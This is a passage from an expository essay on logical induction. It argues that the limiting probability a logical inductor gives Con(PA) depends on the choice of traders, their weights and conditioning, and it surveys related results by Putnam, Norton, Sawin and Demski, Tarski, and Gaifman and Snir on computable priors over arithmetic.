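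If the price of Con(PA) converged to something below 0.66, the buyers would keep buying until they had spent practically all of their 1.998 dollars. Since they never pay more than 66 cents a share, they would end up with at least about 3.03 shares. Each share is worth a dollar in worlds where Con(PA) is true, so in those worlds they would make a profit of at least about 1.03 dollars. The other traders could reduce this by only 0.002 dollars, so the firm would be more than a dollar ahead. The algorithm's prices never allow that, so the limit must be at least 0.66.

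If the list instead began with ten copies of a trader that sells Con(PA) above 0.34, the same reasoning would give a limit of at most 0.34. Both lists contain every efficient trader, and both produce logical inductors over PA.

Changing the weights allows more extreme results. If a buyer who pays up to 0.90 can lose 30 dollars while the rest of the firm can lose only 2, the limit must be at least 0.90. A buyer who can lose 300 dollars can hold the price at 0.99. Both buyers are ordinary traders with capped losses, unlike the trader with an unlimited budget that can fix a price exactly.

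Nobody would choose such a list unless they wanted a particular answer. A more natural list would put short programs first, as Solomonoff did with his hypotheses. This may avoid deliberate bias, but it gives no reason to think the resulting probability for Con(PA) is a good one. A program that buys Con(PA) is about as short as one that sells it, and which is slightly shorter depends on the programming language. Demski's prior had a similar problem with notation.

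### Why the weights are not quite a prior

In *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, cousin_it (2018) argued that Solomonoff's mixture would learn every computable regularity among logical facts, but withdrew the argument after Vanessa Kosoy asked for a proof. In the comments, cousin_it asked whether there was a simple description of what a logical inductor depends on. Kosoy answered that it depends, more or less, on a collection of traders plus a "prior" over them, and on the choice among fixed points when there are several.

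Kosoy put "prior" in quotation marks because understanding one environment may take several traders. In Bayesian reasoning, each hypothesis is a complete account of the evidence, and its probability is the chance that this account is right. A trader may trade on only one kind of sentence, so its weight isn't a probability.

The same discussion illustrates the difference with a sequence whose even-numbered bits are all 1 and whose odd-numbered bits are very hard to predict. A Bayesian starts with equal confidence in two hypotheses. Hypothesis A may predict every even bit with certainty, but it never gives the correct odd bit a probability above 1/2. Hypothesis B correctly predicts every odd bit with certainty and treats the even bits as coin tosses.

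Each odd bit at least doubles the odds on B, and each even bit at most halves them again. Just before every even bit, then, the Bayesian has at least 2/3 confidence in B. Since B gives the next even bit only a probability of 1/2 of being 1, the Bayesian's probability for it can never be higher than

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3,

even after a million even bits that were all 1. The success of B on the odd bits keeps its bad predictions about even bits influential.

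In a market, a trader can bet on the even bits without predicting the odd ones. If the price of "the next even bit is 1" stayed near 2/3, this trader would make about 33 cents a share each time, and would keep winning until the price rose. Garrabrant said in the discussion that no trader can predict all of logic correctly, but that traders can build a track record on parts of it, and the market as a whole will follow them on those parts.

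This is a good answer to the charge that the traders are just a prior under another name, but it applies only where bets pay out. A trader that specialises in Con(PA) cannot build a track record, because the deductive process will never settle its bets. A trader can also bet its winnings from the digits of π on Con(PA), although its skill with digits is no reason to trust it about consistency.

### Moving the limit by conditioning

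A defender of logical induction might hope to remove the problem with a better algorithm. However, the freedom comes from the criterion itself. From any logical inductor over PA, however somebody made it, one can obtain others with very different limits. The argument needs only the theorem on closure under conditioning, which Garrabrant and colleagues prove for prices defined by

Pₙ(φ | ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ).

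*Logical Induction* caps the ratio of the price of "φ and ψ" to the price of ψ at 1, because early prices can be badly incoherent. If "φ and ψ" is priced at 0.12 on day 17 and ψ at 0.01, the uncapped conditional probability would be 1,200 per cent. The paper proves that these conditional prices nevertheless form a logical inductor over the base theory with ψ added, provided that ψ is consistent with the theory.

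The theorem holds because a trader can imitate any trade at the conditional prices by trading at the original ones. To imitate buying one share of φ at a conditional price p, the trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells p shares of ψ. By the definition of p, these two transactions together cost nothing. If ψ is true, the trader ends up with 1 − p if φ is true and −p if it is false, exactly as if it had bought φ at p. If ψ is false, both kinds of share are worthless, so the trader neither gains nor loses. A trader that exploited the conditional prices could therefore exploit the original market as well, apart from some details about capped prices.

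Let φ be Con(PA), and suppose that a logical inductor over PA gives it a limiting probability of 0.50. Suppose also that the language contains ten yes/no symbols that PA's axioms don't constrain. (If it doesn't, we can add them before building the inductor.) The argument has four steps.

1. The ten symbols can spell 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different strings of bits. Given that φ is false, the limiting probabilities of these strings add up to 1, so at least one string σ has a probability of at most 1/1,024.
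2. Let ψ be the sentence "φ is true, or the symbols spell σ", and condition the inductor on ψ. By the theorem, the result is a logical inductor over PA with ψ added.
3. Adding ψ gives no new theorems in the original language of arithmetic. In any model of PA, we are free to interpret the ten symbols so that they spell σ, which makes ψ true. So if PA and ψ together imply an arithmetical sentence, that sentence was already true in every model of PA, and PA already proved it.
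4. We can therefore ignore all sentences that contain the new symbols. What remains is a logical inductor over PA itself, in the original language.

Since φ implies ψ, the new limiting probability of φ is

P∞(φ | ψ) = 0.50 / P∞(ψ) ≥ 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50/1,024) = 1,024/1,025,

or about 0.999. Twenty symbols would bring it to within one in a million of 1. To lower the probability instead, we exchange φ and its negation throughout, and ten symbols take φ from 0.50 to 1/1,025 or less.

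Using m symbols multiplies the odds on φ by at least 2ᵐ, whatever they were before. An inductor that began with 0.01 for Con(PA) would reach at least 0.91 with ten symbols and 0.9999 with twenty. Every independent sentence starts with some positive probability, by non-dogmatism, so the method works for all of them. It also works for several sentences at once if we take φ to be their conjunction, provided PA does not refute that conjunction.

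The new market is computable even if no one can identify σ, because σ is a fixed string of ten bits. A randomly chosen string would usually do nearly as well. At most 99 of the 1,024 strings can have a probability above 0.01 given that φ is false, so more than 90 per cent of the strings would raise φ to 0.99 or higher.

Conditioning on ψ would be right if the reasoner had learned that ψ is true. Someone who thinks it very unlikely that the symbols spell σ should take "φ or σ" as strong evidence for φ. Here, though, nobody has learned anything, and we chose ψ only for its effect on the price. The criterion cannot distinguish the two cases, because the new market satisfies it with PA as its base theory and no mention of ψ or the extra symbols.

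All the theorems about logical inductors then apply to the new market. It is coherent and undogmatic in the limit, is well calibrated on decidable sentences, and can learn from data. It also satisfies the Occam bounds, though perhaps with a smaller constant. So none of these properties is a reason to prefer the original probability of 0.50 to the new one of 0.999.

### Why one cannot simply take an average

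If there is no reason to prefer one logical inductor to another, a natural compromise is to average them. Averaging works for ordinary priors, because the average of two probability distributions is also a probability distribution. Sam Eisenstat asked whether the average of two logical inductors is always a logical inductor, and *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample.

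For any logical inductor P over PA and each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "On day n, the price of this sentence in P is below 1/2." As with the similar sentence that motivated continuous trading, traders could profit from any price clearly above or below 1/2. P's price for χₙ on day n therefore tends to 1/2 as n grows, and is sometimes just below 1/2 and sometimes at or just above it.

The truth of χₙ depends only on P's price, which one can calculate by running P long enough. A second inductor, Q, can use the same algorithm but give its traders enough time to do this calculation. They will exploit any lasting error, so Q's price for χₙ on day n gets close to 1 when χₙ is true and close to 0 when it is false. Q is still a logical inductor in the ordinary sense, because its traders include all the polynomial-time ones.

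The average of the two prices is close to 3/4 when χₙ is true and close to 1/4 when it is false. An ordinary trader with no time to run P can therefore tell from the price whether χₙ is true. It buys a share whenever the price is near 3/4 and sells one whenever it is near 1/4, waits for the deductive process to settle that sentence, and repeats. Each round earns about 25 cents, so the trader exploits the average.

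The counterexample depends on two inductors of very different strength. A commenter asked whether averaging might still work for inductors whose traders can see each other's prices, since Q then couldn't know things that P's traders cannot find out. Another commenter noted that restricting the kinds of trader and fixing a weighting over them gives a natural convex set of forecasters. That would allow averaging, but someone would have to choose the weights first.

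The failure also concerns only the prices before the limit. PA eventually settles every χₙ, so P, Q and their average all agree about these sentences in the limit. The average of the two limits is still a coherent prior. But even if such an average were always the limit of some logical inductor, averaging would not remove the arbitrary choice, because one would need a reason for the weights. Suppose one inductor gives Con(PA) a limit of 0.999 and another gives it 0.001. Equal weights give 0.50, and weighting the first nine times as heavily gives about 0.90.

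### Does the choice matter only up to a constant?

Solomonoff's method faces the same criticism because the universal semimeasure gives more weight to sequences with short programs, and a program's length depends on the universal machine that runs it. In most programming languages, it takes less code to print zeros forever than to print ten zeros followed by ones forever. But one could design a language in which the second program is shorter. After seeing ten zeros, someone who used that language might expect the next bit to be a 1.

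The reply is that these differences are bounded. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it has a translator program of fixed length. If the translator is 100 bits long, a program for the second machine is at most 100 bits longer on the first. The first machine therefore gives any sequence at least about 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the weight that the second gives it. That fraction is tiny, but using the first machine instead of the second adds at most about 100 bits to a forecaster's total logarithmic loss, so the choice matters little once there is enough data.

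This reply fits poorly with another that defenders of the method need. When critics object that no program can compute the universal semimeasure, defenders answer that programs can approximate it. But the constant-factor guarantee does not carry over to computable approximations.

The reason is an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior p over infinite sequences of bits, there is a sequence that starts with 0 and in which each later bit is the opposite of the one p considers more likely. A program can generate this sequence, because it can compute p. Yet p gives each later bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of 0.

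A different computable approximation, q, will fail on a different sequence, and it may give p's sequence a positive probability. In that case no constant factor relates the two priors, and they may go on disagreeing however much data they share. Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences would make them all certain from the start that some computable pattern does not occur, although the main attraction of Solomonoff's method was that it could learn any computable pattern. A computer therefore cannot use a universal prior, the kind for which the choice of machine stops mattering with enough data.

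Logical induction partly avoids this dilemma. A computer can calculate its prices on any given day, and its limit gives every computable sequence a positive probability. Putnam's argument does not contradict this, because neither the limit nor the sequence one would construct to defeat it is computable. However, nobody has established the other half of the reply, because the question in *Universal Inductors* about a constant factor between limits is still open.

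Suppose there is always such a factor. The reply would then be a good one for sentences that PA proves or refutes, because the order of the traders would affect how long the market takes to reach its final probabilities for them, but not what those probabilities are. There is also a bound on how much a neglected trader can win before the market catches up. The firm as a whole gains less than 1 dollar and the other copies together lose at most 2, so no copy's weighted gain can exceed 3 dollars. The fortieth trader with a budget of 1 dollar has weight 2⁻⁴¹, so its total winnings can't exceed 3 × 2⁴¹, or about 6.6 trillion dollars. The market could still make expensive mistakes for a very long time before reaching its final probabilities.

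A constant-factor bound is almost no help with Con(PA). In the argument from conditioning, the new inductor's limit never gives an arithmetical sentence more than twice the probability that the original's limit gives it, because conditioning on ψ divides by a number greater than 0.50. The two limits are very close in this sense, yet the probability that PA is inconsistent falls from 0.50 to less than 0.001.

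If φ were a scientific hypothesis, data could make up for this. The ten symbols multiplied the odds on φ by at least 1,024. If that factor were exactly 1,024, ten independent observations, each twice as likely if φ is false as if it is true, would restore the original odds. But PA provides no such observations about its own consistency, since both limits already give every theorem probability 1.

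The only remaining source of evidence is a new axiom. If the reasoner accepts an axiom α that PA does not settle, the odds on φ change by the factor

P∞(α | φ) / P∞(α | not φ).

These two conditional probabilities come from the same limit as the original odds, so they depend on the traders in the same way. When two reasoners with different limits accept the same axiom, their probabilities may move closer together or further apart. A reply based on a constant factor relies on shared evidence eventually outweighing the prior, but here the prior also determines what the evidence supports.

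### Could a neutral rule replace the choice?

The sceptical view would be much weaker if logic alone determined the right probabilities. Norton (2018), in *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, argues that logic alone cannot do this, either in probability theory or in a broad class of other systems that measure how strongly one proposition supports another.

Norton calls such a system complete if it needs no judgements about support from outside. It can use only the deductive relations among propositions, meaning which ones entail which. In a finite set of propositions, each is built from "atoms", the most specific possibilities, exactly one of which is true. If there are three atoms, swapping their names leaves the deductive relations unchanged, so a system that uses only those relations must give all three the same support. In general, the support that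 one proposition gives another can depend only on how many atoms each contains and how many they share.

Norton then requires that these strengths settle down as we describe the possibilities in more detail. For example, we can divide "there will be a solar eclipse on 1 June" into an eclipse in the morning and an eclipse in the afternoon. Eventually, further divisions of this kind should be too trivial to change the strengths.

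The two requirements conflict. Suppose there are two atoms, A and its negation, and we measure support by counting atoms, so each gets 1/2. If we divide A into nine more specific possibilities, A has nine atoms out of ten and its support rises to 9/10. If we then divide the negation into 81, A has nine out of 90 and its support falls to 1/10. If we keep alternating like this, the support for A never settles. The prior that gives equal probability to every consistent assignment of true and false fails in the same way. Norton proves, with an additional assumption about continuity, that only trivial systems, in which all strengths of support converge to a single value, meet both requirements.

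Norton's proof concerns finite sets of propositions, but a neutral prior over the completions of PA fails even more directly. If we treat provably equivalent sentences as the same, we can exchange any independent sentence of PA for any other and preserve all the deductive relations among sentences. (The sentences then form the countable atomless Boolean algebra.) A prior that used only these relations would therefore have to give every independent sentence the same probability. If a sentence φ is independent, so is its negation, so each would have probability 1/2. But PA with φ added is still incomplete, so there is a sentence χ that it does not settle. "φ and χ" and "φ and not χ" are then both independent, so each would also need a probability of 1/2. Their probabilities must add up to that of φ, which would have to be 1 and not 1/2.

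One could respond by basing the prior on more than deductive relations, for example by favouring short arithmetical sentences or treating Π1 sentences differently from Σ1 sentences. Norton considers similar proposals for preferred languages and preferred ways of dividing up the possibilities. He objects that the preference needs a reason, and that this reason would itself be a judgement about inductive support that comes from outside the system. He makes the same complaint about subjective Bayesianism, where a freely chosen prior breaks the symmetry between atoms only by adding information that the rules of probability did not supply.

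Norton's conclusion fits logical induction well. The criterion treats Con(PA) and its negation alike and puts almost no constraint on how to divide probability between them. The algorithm divides it only because the list of traders, their weights and the price search supply the extra information.

Some choices may still be less arbitrary than others. Norton's argument implies that a reason for preferring one limit has to come from outside the calculus, but there may be good reasons there. Someone who believes that the axioms of PA are true of the whole numbers has a reason to expect no contradiction from them, and could choose the weights so that Con(PA) ends up at 0.99. Someone else might get 0.99 only because of the order in which a computer happened to list the traders. Even if the two markets had exactly the same prices, only the first person would have a reason to trust the price of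 Con(PA).

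## Which demands on a prior a computable reasoner can meet

Someone who trusts the axioms of PA can weight the traders so that Con(PA) ends up with probability 0.99. They would presumably also want every other true Π1 sentence to end up near 1. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no method can have all three of these properties: a program can compute the probabilities as they develop, the probabilities are coherent in the limit, and the probability of every true Π1 sentence approaches 1 as the reasoner sees all its instances. The last is Gaifman's condition restricted to claims with a single "for every".

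The conflict is older than logical induction. Mercier and colleagues recount that Hilary Putnam set two conditions for an inductive logic. Its language should be rich enough to state scientific hypotheses, which they take to require at least the language of arithmetic. Its probabilities should also be accessible in some sense, because Putnam thought of an inductive logic as the design for a machine that learns from data.

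They measure accessibility by how complicated a definition the prior needs. The levels of the scale are:

- **Δ1, or computable.** A program can calculate every probability to any accuracy you ask for.
- **Δ2, or limit-computable.** A program can produce guesses that converge to every probability, but there may be no way to tell how far off the current guess is.
- **Δ3.** The guesses come from a program that can consult a halting oracle. Each later level allows a stronger oracle, which solves the halting problem for programs that use the previous one.

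A prior on this scale is arithmetically definable, meaning that a formula of arithmetic specifies its probabilities. Some priors are too complicated to fall at any level of the scale.

With a halting oracle, a program could calculate a Δ2 prior to any accuracy. To find P(φ) to within 0.01, it would go through the guesses in order and use the oracle to check whether a search for a later guess more than 0.01 away would ever halt. Because the guesses converge, the program eventually reaches one for which the search would never halt, and that guess is within 0.01 of P(φ).

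### Believing every true Π1 sentence

Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up the best-known result about this conflict after a workshop in July 2013. MIRI's *New report* announced the release of their write-up in 2014. The theorem concerns a method with these properties:

- A program computes probabilities P₁(φ), P₂(φ), … that converge to a limit P(φ) for every sentence φ.
- The limit is 1 for every true Π1 sentence.
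- The limit has some plausible coherence properties.

The conclusion is that some short, true Π2 sentences have arbitrarily low limiting probabilities.

The theorem has a short proof that assumes only two coherence conditions. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1, and "for some x, φ(x)" must be at least as probable as each of its instances. We also treat "not every" as another way of writing "some … not".

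A Σ2 sentence states that for some m, every n passes a mechanical check. If the sentence is true, some number k serves as m. The claim that every n passes the check for k is then a true Π1 sentence, so its limiting probability is 1. This claim implies the Σ2 sentence, which must therefore be at least as probable. So the method assigns limiting probability 1 to every true Σ2 sentence.

Now let ψ be the sentence

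"For every m there is an n greater than m such that Pₙ(ψ) < 0.01."

The sentence ψ states that its own probability falls below 0.01 on infinitely many days. A sentence of arithmetic can refer to itself through its code number, as in Gödel's proof. Since a program computes Pₙ, the condition after the quantifiers can be checked mechanically, so ψ is a Π2 sentence.

Suppose ψ is false. Its probability then stays at 0.01 or above from some day on, so its limit P(ψ) is at least 0.01. But the negation of ψ is then a true Σ2 sentence, which has a limiting probability of 1, so P(ψ) = 0. This contradiction shows that ψ is true. Its probability therefore falls below 0.01 infinitely often, so its limit is at most 0.01.

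We can replace 0.01 with any smaller positive number, or even let ψ state that, for every k, its own probability falls below 1/k infinitely often. This ψ is still a Π2 sentence, and the same argument shows that it is true and that its limiting probability is 0. This also violates non-dogmatism, because PA does not refute any true sentence.

Some assignments satisfy the assumptions, but they are unattractive. One settles every Σ1 and Π1 sentence correctly in the limit, and gives every more complicated claim probability 1 if it starts with "for some" and 0 if it starts with "for every". It therefore gives probability 0 to "for every number there is a larger one", which PA proves. Full coherence excludes such assignments, but it also excludes every other way of giving probability 1 to all true Π1 sentences.

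None of this depends on markets. The post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proves that any method satisfying uniform coherence, a forerunner of *Inductive Coherence*, converges to a coherent, limit-computable distribution. Such a method therefore faces the same restriction as a logical inductor.

### The full condition and Tarski's theorem

Applied to sentences with any number of quantifiers, Gaifman's condition leaves only one coherent prior over PA, the one that matches truth in the standard model. (The statement of this theorem by Mercier and colleagues prints a product of two probabilities where additivity, and the proof, require a sum.)

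Demski had used the same induction on quantifiers in July 2013. Laurent (2013), in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, had started a mailing-list discussion of the prior that Hutter and colleagues constructed, and Demski replied that no computable sequence of guesses can converge to a prior that satisfies the full condition.

In fact, the prior is beyond every level of the scale. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of true arithmetical sentences. If there were such a formula, True(x), one could construct a sentence λ equivalent to "λ does not satisfy True". Then λ would be true exactly when it did not satisfy True, which contradicts the assumption that the true sentences are exactly those that satisfy True.

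A formula of arithmetic that defined the prior would also define arithmetical truth, because a sentence would be true if and only if its probability was above one half. No formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so none can define the prior.

Although each step of the induction is simple, no single formula defines truth for all sentences. One formula defines truth for sentences with one quantifier, another for sentences with two alternating quantifiers, and so on, with each formula more complicated than the one before.

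Marcus Hutter accepted Demski's point but did not think it defeated the prior. He described the prior as a theoretical gold standard, like Solomonoff's mixture, and said he meant it as a model of induction, not of uncertainty about true but unprovable sentences. Someone unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2 could treat the axioms of PA as universal hypotheses and arithmetical facts as data that confirm them.

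Hutter also conceded that his prior is much further from computability than Solomonoff's, which is limit-computable. This difference matters more than he allowed, because a program can converge to Solomonoff's mixture by running for longer, which gives the extra computing time a clear purpose. No program can converge to Hutter's prior on all sentences, so anyone approximating it must choose which sentences to get wrong. Hutter proposed that an approximation should preserve Gaifman's condition at least for hypotheses of practical interest, but this requires some way of identifying those hypotheses.

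### What is possible without the condition

Mercier and colleagues next drop Gaifman's condition and require only coherence as defined here, which demands certainty about what PA proves rather than about what is true. Some limit-computable priors meet this requirement. A program with a halting oracle can build a completion of PA by going through all sentences in order, adding each one if the theory so far does not refute it and adding its negation otherwise. The oracle determines whether a search for a refutation would succeed. Giving probability 1 to the sentences in this completion and 0 to all others yields a coherent Δ2 prior.

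Such a prior cannot learn, since all its probabilities are 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues improve on it by building several completions, which start from different empirical assumptions, and taking a weighted average. This average can learn something but is still dogmatic. For example, if PA leaves open all four combinations of truth values for two sentences, any average of three completions must give at least one combination probability 0.

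Demski's sentence-drawing prior is also limit-computable, and it gives every sentence consistent with the axioms a positive probability. The limit P∞ of any computable logical inductor has both properties. It is limit-computable, or Δ2, because a program computes the price Pₙ(φ) for each day n, and these prices converge to P∞(φ).

No coherent prior over PA can be computable. Mercier and colleagues prove this with what they call a "leftmost-path" construction, which would turn a computable prior into a program for building a completion of PA:

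1. List all sentences of arithmetic as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on.
2. Calculate the probabilities of φ₁ and its negation more and more accurately until one of them is definitely above 0. This must happen eventually, because they add up to 1. Keep that sentence.
3. Do the same with φ₂ and its negation, but look for one whose conjunction with the sentence already kept has a positive probability. Continue in this way through the list.

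A conjunction with a positive probability cannot contradict PA, so the program never keeps an inconsistent set of sentences. It settles every sentence on the list, and it never keeps the negation of a theorem, because that has probability 0. The result would be a computable completion of PA, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. (The name comes from picturing the choices as a branching tree, in which the program follows one path with positive probability.)

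If a program can approximate a coherent prior from below, giving ever better lower bounds on the probability of every sentence, then the prior is computable. Lower bounds on the negation of a sentence also give upper bounds on the sentence itself. For example, if the negation of φ has a probability of at least 0.69, then φ has a probability of at most 0.31. Approximation from below therefore offers no middle ground between computable and limit-computable coherent priors. A program can approximate the universal semimeasure from below even though it is uncomputable, because its probabilities can add up to less than 1.

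Mercier and colleagues find the result disappointing. They regard a prior that is computable only in the limit (Δ2) as no more useful in practice than one that no formula can define. Statisticians also rely on results about limits, but they usually know how fast their estimates converge, whereas a Δ2 prior comes with no known rate of convergence.

This complaint is too pessimistic about logical inductors when the sentences are decidable. Their prices for such sentences often become sensible long before a proof arrives, although the theorems that establish this give no useful bounds on how long it takes. The complaint is fair for Con(PA). From a price of 0.30 on some day, we can conclude only that the limit is strictly between 0 and 1, and no later proof will show how close the price was to that limit.

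One remedy they suggest is to stop requiring certainty about every theorem. A reasoner might only have to be certain of B after learning both A and "A implies B". Eisenstat's prior, which a program can compute, already has this property because it respects "and", "or" and "not". The drawback is that Demski's theorem on manipulation applies to computable priors of this kind if the reasoner conditions directly on each theorem, which is why Eisenstat had to change what the reasoner conditions on.

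### All the truths together

A limit-computable prior can assign a high probability to any particular truth of arithmetic that PA does not settle, but it must assign probability 0 to all the truths taken together. Otherwise, as in the argument for logical inductors, a program with a halting oracle could pick out the true sentences by comparing probabilities. Arithmetical truth would then be Δ2, which contradicts Tarski's theorem.

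The set of true Π1 sentences also gets probability 0. This matters to someone who cares mainly about consistency claims, which are Π1, and who might otherwise not mind the problem because the difficulty in Tarski's theorem comes from truths with many quantifiers. The proof uses programs with a halting oracle, some of which halt and output 0 and others 1. No program with the same oracle can sort all such programs into two classes so that those that output 0 are in one and those that output 1 are in the other.

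A completion of PA that contains every true Π1 sentence does separate them. If one of the programs outputs 0, its run has a finite record, and PA can verify every step except some of the oracle's answers. When the oracle answers that a program halts, PA can prove this from that program's finite run. When it answers that a program never halts, the answer is a true Π1 sentence, so the completion contains it. The completion therefore contains "this program outputs 0". If the program outputs 1 instead, the completion contains "this program outputs 1" and the negation of "this program outputs 0".

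Suppose a Δ2 prior gave these completions a total probability of 0.10. Some finite conjunction of true Π1 sentences would then have a probability of at most 0.12. Among the completions that contain this conjunction, those with every true Π1 sentence would have most of the probability. So if we classified each program by the more probable answer to whether it outputs 0, we would never misclassify a member of either group. A program with a halting oracle could calculate these answers and so separate the two groups, which is impossible. The total probability must therefore be 0.

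This explains why the three properties that Garrabrant and colleagues list cannot all hold. If every true Π1 sentence had probability 1, then by countable additivity the probability that they are all true would also be 1.

The result also rules out any positive lower bound on the limiting probabilities that a logical inductor over PA gives to true Π1 sentences. A finite conjunction of true Π1 sentences is equivalent to a single true Π1 sentence, and its limiting probability falls towards 0 as more of these truths are added. Every logical inductor over PA therefore gives some true Π1 sentences limiting probabilities below 0.01, and some below one in a million.

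### Restricting the condition to a list

A computable reasoner therefore cannot meet Gaifman's condition even when it is restricted to Π1 sentences, but it can meet the condition for any list of true Π1 sentences that a program can print. If the list is added to the base theory, a logical inductor over the larger theory assigns each sentence on the list a probability that converges to 1. For example, the list could contain Con(PA), then the consistency of PA with Con(PA) added, and so on through all finite stages.

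No such list implies every true Π1 sentence, so the reasoner will still give some of the remaining ones very low probabilities. Adding the sentences as axioms also carries a serious risk. Every false Π1 sentence has a counterexample that PA can verify, so a single false sentence on the list would make the base theory inconsistent. Whoever writes the list therefore needs good reasons from outside PA to believe every sentence on it.

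One could also define the prior only for sentences below some level of complexity. Mercier and colleagues point out that this makes definable priors possible, because there is a truth formula for each fixed level. But a computable prior could then cover only sentences whose quantifiers all have explicit upper limits, such as "for every n below 1,000". They call this restriction "draconian", since most interesting mathematical claims have no such limits.

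### Allowing a halting oracle

A reasoner with a halting oracle could settle Con(PA) by asking whether a search for a contradiction in PA ever halts, and it could settle every other Π1 sentence the same way. One could then add all true Π1 sentences to PA and apply Demski's procedure to the larger set of axioms. The resulting prior is coherent, and it gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence and positive probability to every sentence consistent with those axioms.

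A reasoner with the oracle has the same difficulty with Π2 sentences that a computable reasoner has with Π1 sentences, because it can check each instance but not the general claim. For example, it can use the oracle to find out, for any m, whether there is a pair of twin primes above m, but no single question of this kind settles whether there are infinitely many twin primes.

Sawin and Demski's theorem likewise shifts up one level. If a program with a halting oracle produces the probabilities Pₙ, the self-referential sentence ψ becomes a Π3 sentence, with a third alternating quantifier. Such a method must therefore disbelieve some true Π3 sentence if it believes every true Π2 sentence. Stronger oracles move the problem to higher levels but never remove it.

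The lowest level at which a suitable prior exists depends on whether it must also be coherent about everything else:

| Sentences the prior must get right | Prior defined only for these sentences | Prior coherent over all of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All Σ1 and Π1 sentences | Δ2 | Δ3 |
| All Σ2 and Π2 sentences | Δ3 | Δ4 |
| All Σ3 and Π3 sentences | Δ4 | Δ5 |
| All sentences | No level | No level |

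Coherence over the whole language requires one extra level in each row, because the prior must also choose consistently among sentences that the known truths leave undecided. Programs without an oracle can converge only to priors at Δ2, so they cannot reach full coherence even in the first row. An oracle helps locate the limits of computable reasoning, but nobody can build one.

### Keeping the condition for observations

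The remaining option is to keep Gaifman's condition for empirical matters, where the case for it was strongest. *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) does this by giving every arithmetical truth probability 1 from the start and leaving only claims about empirical predicates uncertain.

The whole prior then lies beyond every level of the scale, because it contains arithmetical truth. Gaifman and Snir therefore measure its complexity only on "elementary" sentences, which combine particular observations without quantifiers, such as "B(3) and not B(7)". The probabilities of these sentences determine all the others. If B records the tosses of a fair coin, any pattern of n results has probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is easy to compute, so they classify this prior as computable. Computing the probabilities of sentences with quantifiers may require going up one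 level for each alternation of quantifiers.

Gaifman and Snir prove that under this approach, as the reasoner learns whether B holds of 0, 1, 2 and so on, its probability for every sentence about B tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false. This happens with probability 1, however many quantifiers the sentence has. They also prove that if two reasoners' priors give probability 0 to the same events, their probabilities for all sentences almost surely converge to each other as they see the same data. Two logical inductors that disagree about Con(PA) have no comparable shared evidence.

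Gaifman and Snir caution that these are "inner answers", because "with probability 1" means probability 1 under the reasoner's own prior. A reasoner whose prior excludes the truth may never find it.

Some dogmatism of this kind is unavoidable even in their framework. Let τ be the sentence stating that B holds of exactly the code numbers of true arithmetical sentences. A single sentence can state this by giving rules for truth, for example that B holds of the code of a negation if and only if it does not hold of the code of the sentence negated. τ could be true, since an empirical predicate could happen to have this pattern. But every prior definable in their sense gives τ probability 0. If τ had positive probability, an arithmetical sentence φ would be true exactly when the conjunction of τ and "B holds of the code of φ" had positive probability, and this would define arithmetical truth.

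Gaifman and Snir conclude that, in general, a prior must be more complex to be less dogmatic. For example, if the language adds only predicates to arithmetic, some Δ2 prior gives a positive probability to every possible law of the form "for every x" about those predicates, but no computable prior does.

The main drawback for studying logical uncertainty, though, is that the reasoner has no doubts about arithmetic. It gives probability 1 to Con(PA) and every other arithmetical truth, and no program can calculate those probabilities. Mercier and colleagues also object that judging a prior by its elementary sentences defeats the purpose of including arithmetic, since the only arithmetic in those sentences is numerals. They wanted a rich language so that the reasoner could have accessible probabilities for complicated claims, and Gaifman and Snir's measure leaves those claims out.

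One can avoid this drawback by combining their treatment of observations with ordinary doubt about arithmetic. One can use the limit of any logical inductor over PA as the prior for arithmetical sentences, and choose the pattern of B independently. B holds of everything with probability 1/2, fails only at 0 with probability 1/4, only at 1 with probability 1/8, only at 2 with probability 1/16, and so on. For each pattern, one can rewrite a sentence about B as a sentence of arithmetic and look up its probability. When B fails only at 2, for example, "B(x)" becomes "x is not 2".

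The combined prior is coherent and limit-computable, and its probability for Con(PA) is the same as the logical inductor's. It also becomes certain of a law about B. After the reasoner has observed that B holds of the first ten numbers, the only alternatives left are exceptions at 10 or later, with a total probability of 1/2,048. The probability that B holds of everything is then

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2,048) = 1,024/1,025,

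or about 0.999, and it tends to 1 as the observations continue. There is no ceiling of 0.80, as there was in the raven example, because this prior gives no probability to an exception at a nonstandard number.

The patterns in this example are very limited, since B can fail at most once, but one could include others. A more basic limitation is that Gaifman's condition can hold only for claims about B alone, not for every formula that contains B. For example, "x codes no contradiction, and B either holds of x or does not" contains B, but saying that it holds for every x amounts to stating Con(PA).

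No logical inductor over PA in the language with B can have this prior as its limit, because uniform non-dogmatism requires a positive probability for the law's rival, in which B holds for every standard number but fails for some nonstandard one. Anyone who wants a reasoner to become certain of empirical laws must therefore give up uniform non-dogmatism, and with it the current logical induction criterion. This seems reasonable if each observation has a standard number.

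## Whether independent sentences have right answers that a prior could miss

The theorems about logical inductors allow the probability of Con(PA) to converge to 0.01. Whether that limit is a mistake depends on whether Con(PA) is true or false regardless of what PA proves. If independent sentences have truth values, a prior can be badly wrong about them, and a good method of choosing priors would be worth having. Otherwise, there is no right answer to get wrong, and choosing a limit is more like choosing a convention.

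The answer may not be the same for all independent sentences. In November 1940 Rudolf Carnap heard Gödel lecture on the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. According to van Atten and Kennedy, Carnap afterwards wrote a private note about remarks he had planned to make, including that the undecidable sentences of Gödel's 1931 paper seem to differ from propositions such as the axiom of choice.

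### Sentences of arithmetic

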